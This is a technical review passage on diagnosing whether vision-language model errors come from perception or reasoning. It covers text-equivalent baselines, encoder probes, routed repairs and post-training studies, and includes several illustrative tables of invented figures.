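A hard task can hide a perception problem. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to give its whole Sokoban plan in one response, it solved 8.9% of levels from text and 1.3% from images, a loss of 7.6 points out of a possible 8.9. In the interactive maze, the loss was 37.7 points. Zhang and colleagues take the smaller loss in Sokoban as a sign that planning failures mask perception failures. That reading fits the losses in points, but as a share of the text score, the loss was larger in Sokoban (85%) than in the maze (45%). An evaluation should therefore report both scores, not just their difference.

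*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL played chess worse than a player choosing random legal moves, whether they were given a picture of the board or the standard text notation. Misread pictures therefore can't be the only problem, but with both scores so low, comparing them can't show how well the models read the picture.

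A model can also score higher from images than from text. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct correctly named the object in a marked Sokoban cell 62.1% of the time from images and 27.5% from text, and it also solved more mazes from images. Long grids of symbols are evidently hard for it to read. In other cases, text makes a problem easier than the picture could. *Knowing Is Not Seeing* (2026) gave models 28 physics puzzles designed for people, who passed 61% of them on average within four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 when given the game state as structured text, while no model solved more than 9 without that text. The study concludes that text, not vision, unlocks physical reasoning. But such text can supply exact positions and sizes that a person looking at the screen has to estimate, so misperception may not explain the whole gap.

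The diagnosis also depends on the task, even for models of the same generation. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that models reasoned well from text descriptions but scored near random on most tasks when given images, and attributed the gap to converting images into words. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models in multiplayer games, found adequate perception but weak strategic reasoning. *Denser Input, Worse Agent* (2026) found both kinds of error in one exploration task. Models that received images had particular trouble with object orientation, while models' beliefs about the scene drifted from turn to turn at similar rates whether they received images or text.

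For the newest closed models in these comparisons, reading a clearly drawn board is no longer the main problem. In interactive Sokoban, the visual costs of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 4.0 and −3.1 points, with intervals that include zero. Of their 140 failed attempts, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. GridProbe labels these failures as planning errors because neither of its other two tests finds a fault, but the unsolvable levels support that label. Perception still depends on how the board is drawn. On maze boards with flat colours and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of cells correctly, and adding numbers along the edge raised this to 88.8%.

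### Perception errors with the evidence encoded

Wang and colleagues trace most failures on abstract puzzles to perception, while Veikherman and colleagues estimate that most errors of two VLMs are utilisation failures. These findings are compatible because a perception error can arise in the encoder, in fusion or in the decoder. Every error in Veikherman and colleagues' test was a wrong colour, material or shape, so an evaluator who saw only the outputs would have called them all perception errors.

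Suppose 80 out of 100 wrong answers are perception errors. If the evidence was encoded in 70% of those 80, the rate Veikherman and colleagues measured for Qwen with their probe, then 56 are perception errors with the evidence present, 24 are perception errors without it, and 20 are reasoning errors. The 70% was measured on photographs and may not hold for puzzles, and nobody has measured both rates on the same set of puzzles.

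The describe-first experiments contain evidence that some of the missing facts were available. When GPT-4o improved with its own descriptions, the same weights had produced those descriptions from the same pictures. The model now had the facts in words, but anything true that the descriptions added about a picture must already have been recoverable from the encoder's output.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case in a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking. When the researchers swapped the image while the model was reasoning, its accuracy fell from its normal 88.8% to 34.1%. It recovered to 85.4% when they asked again in a further turn. Most of the wrong answers misdescribed the new image and would count as perception errors, even though the model could read that image. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's control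 of its own attention.

Most of the studies of model internals cover open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't inspect the vectors of a model like GPT-6.1, so they don't know whether its remaining perception errors have the same causes.

### What to report

A benchmark score helps to identify the failing stage only if it comes with a few other measurements on the same questions:

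- **A blind baseline**, along with the score for guessing.
- **A text-equivalent score**, with a check that the model can read the text format.
- **An encoder readout**, where the weights are available, with a note of how many labelled examples it used and whether it received the location of the relevant object.
- **A calibrated score**, corrected for any preference for particular answer letters, as in Zhang's matching experiments.
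- **Intervals** for every score and for the differences between them.

Confidence intervals are essential when an evaluation compares only a few models. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.34 between how well 13 models extracted the state of a game and how well their programs played it, and concluded that the two abilities are largely independent. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.75, so the two abilities could also be closely related.

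The next table shows invented results for two open models on 400 four-option multiple-choice questions about floor plans, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measurement | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 52 [47, 57] | 52 [47, 57] |
| Blind baseline (guessing: 25) | 31 [27, 36] | 46 [41, 51] |
| Calibrated score | 54 [49, 59] | 53 [48, 58] |
| Text equivalent of the plan | 90 [87, 93] | 58 [53, 63] |
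| Encoder readout | 84 [80, 87] | 86 [82, 89] |

An ordinary leaderboard would show only the first row, where the models are tied. Model A answers 90% of the questions when it gets the plan as text, so it can do the reasoning, and most of its errors come from reading the image. Calibration adds only 2 points, so a preference for certain answer letters is not the main cause. The encoder readout is high, so the next places to check are the connector and the decoder. A readout of 40% could have meant a problem with either the encoder or the readout itself.

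Model B still gets 42% of the questions wrong from text. Its main weakness is reasoning, unless it has trouble reading the text format. Its high encoder readout has little bearing on this diagnosis. The model also scores 46% with no image, which means many questions must give away their answers and the picture contributes very little to its score.

Model B scores 6 points higher from text than from images, but the intervals for the two scores overlap. Because both scores come from the same questions, the evaluator can look at the answers that changed. If 60 questions were right only from text and 36 only from the image, the difference is (60 − 36) / 400 = 6 points, with an interval of about 1 to 11. With different questions for each format, the interval would have run from about −1 to 13, leaving it in doubt whether the model does worse with images at all.

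## How should a diagnosis guide the choice of fix?

The two floor-plan models in the last example have the same score, but they need different repairs. Model A has to get better at reading images, and model B at reasoning. Most of the diagnoses in the earlier sections suggest a repair:

| Diagnosis | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|
| The photograph is too poor or too coarse to show the detail | A clearer photograph, higher resolution or more vectors per image |
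| The encoder's output lacks the detail | A better encoder, or more training for this one |
| The connector loses the detail | Connector training, or less compression |
| The image tokens hold the evidence, but it doesn't reach the answer position | Changes to attention, or decoder tuning |
| The answer position holds the answer, but the output doesn't reflect it | Calibration if the output is merely skewed, otherwise tuning of the later layers |
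| The model recognises the object but doesn't recall a fact about it | A question that names the object |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Retrieval from an outside source |
| The question has several readings | A clearer question |

Zhang and Veikherman et al. both argue that different failures need different remedies. That is reasonable, but a diagnosis is worth making only if the matched repair works better than the one a team would have tried anyway. Veikherman et al. provide a little support for matching. In their work, extra attention to the object corrected about twice the share of errors when their probe had found the evidence as when it had not.

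### Four checks and five outcomes

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, built a system that picks a repair for each question. (This is a different Vo from the one who tested models on three-legged birds.) Their questions need a fact that the picture doesn't show, such as the country a palace is in or the region a moth comes from. For each question and each model, they ran up to four checks:

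1. **Does the model recognise the entity?** The researchers ask "Is the plant in the image …?" once with the right name and three times with wrong names of the same general kind. The model has to say yes to the first and no to the other three. If it doesn't, the outcome is *unknown entity*.
2. **Did poor image quality cause the recognition failure?** The datasets contain few bad photographs, so the researchers made some. They took pictures that the model recognised and added blur, noise, compression and lower resolution in up to four steps. The first version that the model no longer recognised became a *visual-evidence failure*.
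3. **Does the model answer the original question correctly?** If it recognised the entity and the answer is right, the outcome is *success*.
4. **Does it answer correctly when the question names the entity?** "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?", with the picture still there. If the model now succeeds, the outcome is *unrecallable fact*. If it fails again, the outcome is *unknown fact*.

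In one example, a model mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and placed it in Beijing, which is an unknown-entity error. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but said it lives on the east coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia, so the fourth check would be used to decide between the two factual outcomes.

The questions came from PopVQA (celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings) and from a set about plants and animals in iNaturalist. Vo and colleagues dropped every question that any of their four VLMs could answer when shown a white image. They also dropped yes-or-no questions and questions that offered alternatives, which left 6,979 questions. The table shows the range across the four models and excludes the artificial visual-evidence failures.

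| Outcome | PopVQA (%) | iNaturalist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |
| Success (best model) | 34.9 | 20.8 |

The recognition test is hard to pass by luck. A model that always says yes fails it, and one that guesses yes or no at random passes 1 time in 16. But the test may be too easy for a model that recognizes only the general type of thing in an image. The wrong names for an insect are those of other insects, so a model that can tell only that the insect is some kind of moth can still reject "grasshopper" and "beetle". If it then gives the wrong region, the error counts as a factual one, even though the model never identified which moth it was.

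The unknown-fact category probably also contains some nearly right answers. For example, the reference answer for the height of a sweet cherry is "15–32 metres", and the judge, a small language model, may reject a slightly different range whether or not the question names the tree.

Vo and colleagues describe the labels as operational, meaning that a label records how a model behaved on these tests but does not establish what caused the error, or that the error had only one cause.

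### Predicting the outcome before the answer

The checks require the correct entity and the correct answer, which nobody has when a user asks a new question. The researchers therefore trained a probe for each check on the model's vectors at the end of the prompt or at the last image token, before the model writes anything. The scores below are the area under the precision–recall curve, times 100. Random guessing scores the percentage of positive examples, so the chance level differs from row to row.

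| Check | Best probe, average of four models | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognised | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Poor image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Answer correct | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unrecallable or unknown fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because every visual-evidence failure in that comparison uses an artificially damaged picture and every unknown-entity case uses an original. Detecting the damage is enough to tell them apart. The probe may do much worse on the bad photographs people actually take, with the object half out of the frame or seen from an odd angle.

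The last row matters most for choosing a repair, because the two factual outcomes cover most of the errors. Vo and colleagues call its signal weak, but the chance figure is a little puzzling. The outcome shares imply that unrecallable facts make up roughly 30% of the factual failures, and another probe scored only 33.2 on the same check. Unless the researchers balanced this test set, chance may be closer to 30 and the signal stronger than they suggest.

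Combining the four probes along the tree scored higher on average than training a single classifier to pick one of the five outcomes (49.2 against 41.2). When the researchers trained the probes on PopVQA and tested them on iNaturalist, the image-quality probe still scored 84.9, but the factual-access probe fell to 50.8.

### What the 31 to 39 points are measured against

The predicted outcome then selects a repair, which GPT-5 carries out:

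- **Visual-evidence failure:** GPT-5 generates a cleaner version of the image.
- **Unknown entity:** GPT-5 identifies the entity and adds a short description to the question.
- **Unrecallable fact:** the VLM names the entity, and GPT-5 rewrites the question to include that name, without adding facts.
- **Unknown fact:** the VLM names the entity, and GPT-5 adds one to three short facts relevant to the question.

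The VLM then answers again. If the probes predict success, the first answer stands. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | PopVQA, before → after | iNaturalist, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.0 → 63.9 | 10.1 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.5 → 62.3 | 4.8 → 39.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.1 → 64.3 | 6.3 → 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21.9 → 55.1 | 12.1 → 45.5 |

The gains of 30.8 to 39.3 points are measured against the same model with no help. Vo and colleagues don't compare routing with giving every question the same help, choosing a repair at random, or letting GPT-5 answer by itself. The unknown-fact repair usually produced the largest part of the gain. A short fact about where the pale tussock moth lives, for example, is more or less the answer, so much of this gain may come from knowledge that GPT-5 supplied to the other model.

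To isolate what the diagnosis contributes, let p_d be the share of errors with diagnosis d, and g(r, d) the share of those errors that repair r corrects. Perfect routing, with a matched repair r_d for each diagnosis, corrects

Σ p_d · g(r_d, d)

of the errors. The best single repair corrects the largest value of Σ p_d · g(r, d) that any one r can reach. The diagnosis is worth the difference. These are invented figures in per cent:

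| Diagnosis | Share of errors | Matched repair corrects | Supplying facts corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unrecallable fact | 25 | 70 | 55 |
| Unknown entity | 15 | 40 | 10 |

Routing corrects 59.5% of the errors here, and supplying facts for every question corrects 51.3%, so knowing the diagnosis adds only about 8 points. Misrouted questions would reduce that gain further. If routing were compared only with the unaided model, the whole 59.5% would appear to come from the diagnosis. Routing could still be worthwhile because it makes fewer calls to an expensive model and leaves some correct answers unchanged.

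The experiment shows that these VLMs can benefit from help. It is still unclear whether matching the help to the failure improves results, but the three missing comparisons would be easy to run.

### Training that improves reasoning more than perception

A team that can retrain its model can also train whatever was diagnosed as weak. Developers usually post-train a VLM after its main training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates written solutions, and in reinforcement learning (RL), it gets a reward for correct answers. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies why post-training tends to improve perception less than reasoning.

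They used two puzzles that exist both as text and as pictures: Sudoku, and colouring the nodes of a graph with as few colours as possible so that no two linked nodes match. The model first transcribes the picture and then reasons from its transcription. Perception accuracy is the share of transcriptions that are entirely correct. To measure reasoning accuracy, the researchers replaced the model's transcription with the correct one and let the model continue from there.

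SFT on 2,000 Sudoku puzzles raised the reasoning accuracy of two 2-billion-parameter models by 43.6 and 44.8 points, and their perception accuracy by 9.8 and 0.2. Wu and colleagues trace this to the length of the two parts. The transcription makes up only 2.5% of the tokens in a Sudoku solution, and ordinary SFT counts every token equally. They changed the loss to

L = λ · L_p / |p| + (1 − λ) · L_r / |r|,

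where L_p and L_r are the total losses on the transcription and the reasoning, and |p| and |r| are their lengths in tokens. A larger λ gives the transcription more weight. They also tried a method that sets the weight automatically from the size of each part's gradient. The upper three rows of the table show the share of puzzles solved from the picture after SFT, in per cent.

| Training | Colouring, Qwen3-VL | Colouring, InternVL3.5 | Sudoku, Qwen3-VL | Sudoku, InternVL3.5 |
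|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| SFT, best fixed λ | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| SFT, automatic weight | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary RL | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| RL with a perception reward | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |

RL also improved reasoning more than perception, but the same repair made the results worse. With λ at 0.5, Qwen3-VL's perception accuracy on the colouring task fell to 2.2%, against 22.6% after ordinary RL. The researchers found that this imbalance had a different cause. RL rewards only the final answer, and that reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with a correct transcription. A model that reads the grid perfectly but then makes a reasoning mistake gets no reward for its reading.

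They therefore rewarded the transcription directly, using

R = α · (transcription correct) + (1 − α) · (answer correct).

This helped in three of the four cases and lost 1.6 points in the other. The test sets have only 500 puzzles, and the researchers report the best of several values of α, so the 2.0-point gain and the 1.6-point loss could both be chance. The 6.0-point gain on Sudoku is more convincing.

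The failed attempt is the most useful part of the study for choosing a fix, because it shows that a team has to know why a stage is weak as well as which stage it is. The diagnosis that perception lags behind reasoning was accurate in both SFT and RL, but the fix that worked in SFT did harm in RL.

With a fixed amount of training, both repairs also improve reasoning less when they put more emphasis on perception. The benefit is much smaller outside the puzzles. On three ordinary benchmarks, the automatic weight raised SFT scores by 0 to 3.3 points. A perception reward from another model, which judged whether the transcription was faithful, raised RL scores by 0 to 1.3 points.

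### Perception as a stage of its own

Another way to get around the weak reward is to train on questions that only require reading the picture. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different Wu) did this with RL in three stages: perception, reasoning about text, and reasoning about images.

The researchers used a diagnosis to choose the perception questions. A language model wrote questions from detailed captions of photographs, and the researchers kept only those a VLM answered wrongly from the image but correctly from the caption. This is the text-equivalent test from the previous section, used here to select training data. The researchers then compared the staged model with one trained for the same number of steps on the same data mixed together. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests and four perception tests.

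| Order of training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perception | Qwen3-VL-8B, maths | Qwen3-VL-8B, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training by the researchers | 37.0 | 76.3 | 45.2 | 79.2 |
| All mixed | 40.7 | 76.0 | 49.6 | 79.7 |
| Perception, text, images | 42.3 | 77.2 | 51.1 | 80.4 |
| Text, perception, images | 42.9 | 76.3 | 50.8 | 80.9 |
| Images, text, perception | 37.7 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 79.6 |

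Training perception, text reasoning and visual reasoning in separate stages beats mixing them by about 1.5 points in mathematics. The gain is modest, but it holds up over three runs and 15 benchmarks, where the staged Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 65.8% and the mixed one 63.0%. The order of the stages matters a lot for the older Qwen2.5-VL, which did worse when visual reasoning came before the other two, but not much for Qwen3-VL-8B. Perception doesn't have to come first, since swapping it with text reasoning makes little difference.

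The same split between the models appears when the method of perception training changes. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 42.3% on mathematics when the first stage used RL, but only 37.0% when it used SFT on captions, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-VL averaged 51.1% with either method.

Wu and colleagues attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to perception, but training aimed at perception left most of the perception errors in place. They used a language model as a judge to look for these errors in Qwen's written reasoning on 3,044 mathematics questions. It found them in 857 answers before post-training, 805 after mixed training and 781 after staged training, a drop of at most 9%. The judge agreed with people on 33 of 40 cases, so the difference of 24 between the two training methods is within its margin of error.

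### Repairing a part that is not at fault

Perception training can provide nearly all of its benefit without updating the image encoder. *From Seeing to Thinking* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.6% on six benchmarks with the encoder frozen in all three training stages, and 68.2% with it trainable in the first and last stages. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages were 61.9% and 62.7% respectively. Either the encoder already supplied enough information or the rest of the model learned to make up for what was missing, but a team doesn't need to know which to get most of the benefit.

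Robot policies, by contrast, improved greatly when researchers trained the encoder, although there was no evidence that the original encoder had failed to register the scene. In Zhang's matching task, adapters spread over all layers outperformed adapters of similar size on the heads that the diagnosis had identified.

The best-documented example is a much older study by Nushi and colleagues of the captioning system that described a blender on a cake. People corrected the output of one component at a time for 1,000 photographs. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and other people judged the resulting captions.

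| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8 |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1 |
| Detector, everything | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Ranker | 73.6 |
| All three components | 86.9 |

Correcting the ranker, which picks the final caption, improved the output more than correcting the visual detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The detector made many mistakes, but the ranker's top ten often already included a good caption, and choosing it corrected the output regardless of earlier errors. Correcting the ranker this way could give a satisfactory caption for at most 80.8% of the photographs, because the rest had none in the top ten.

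Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop of 0.7 points is only seven photographs and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correct repair can do damage. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer as well. When people removed the computer, the caption got worse because the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead. In other cases it had the right verb but produced phrases like "A woman holding an office". The language model had learned to work with the detector's usual output, so a better detector needed a better language model too. Because of this interaction, the credit each upgrade gets depends on which one is made first.

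The whole exercise cost $1,850 and required no new components. Developers can't correct a VLM's vectors by hand in the same way, but they can simulate some repairs through the prompt before they pay for training. Adding a correct transcription simulates perfect perception, adding the entity's name simulates perfect recognition, and adding the relevant fact simulates perfect retrieval. If a correct transcription hardly changes accuracy, a better encoder is unlikely to be worth paying for.

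### What to check after a repair

The overall score can rise even if the repair didn't fix the error the team diagnosed. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, mathematics accuracy rose by about 6 points on Qwen3-VL-8B while perception errors fell by only 9%. The team should count the target error itself, on new questions and with the same test that produced the diagnosis. It also helps to compare the repair with an untargeted one that takes the same effort, as Zhang did with the adapters on random heads.

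The next things to check are whether a fix transfers to related tasks, and then whether it damages tasks that used to work. Zhang trained all the adapters on semantic matches only and tested them on the other matching tasks too. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and adapter | Semantic matches | Same scene | Copies, squiggles | Copies, familiar outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 43.0 | 78.2 | 41.4 | 68.6 |
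| Qwen3-VL-8B, selected heads | 71.2 | 93.4 | 55.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all layers | 79.2 | 95.3 | 40.2 | 80.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, none | 35.4 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 92.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, selected heads | 60.5 | 83.7 | 36.6 | 77.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, all layers | 72.8 | 94.1 | 49.2 | 99.3 |

The targeted repair improved everything in Qwen. In InternVL it gained 25 points on the target and 31 on same-scene matching, but lost 15 or 16 points on both kinds of copies. Training random heads in the same layers did much less harm (47.4% and 90.6% on copies). The diagnosis had found the heads that compare images, which InternVL was already using to compare copies, so retraining them for semantic matches probably overwrote part of that ability. Tests limited to semantic matches and photographs of the same scene would have missed the loss.

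New errors can also result from chance variation in a single run. The staged Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.1% in one run on DynaMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, which was 5 points below the original model, but it averaged 68.7% over three runs, 2 points above the original. The loss was more stable on BLINK, a set of visual tasks that people find easy. The original model scored 68.4%, while the staged one scored 64.1% in the single run and 65.4% on average.

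Anyone evaluating a routing system like that of Vo and colleagues should look for correct answers that an unnecessary repair made wrong. If the probes wrongly predict that the VLM doesn't know a fact, and the VLM then misnames the moth, GPT-5 will supply accurate facts about the wrong insect. The published accuracies are net figures, so they don't show how often this happened.
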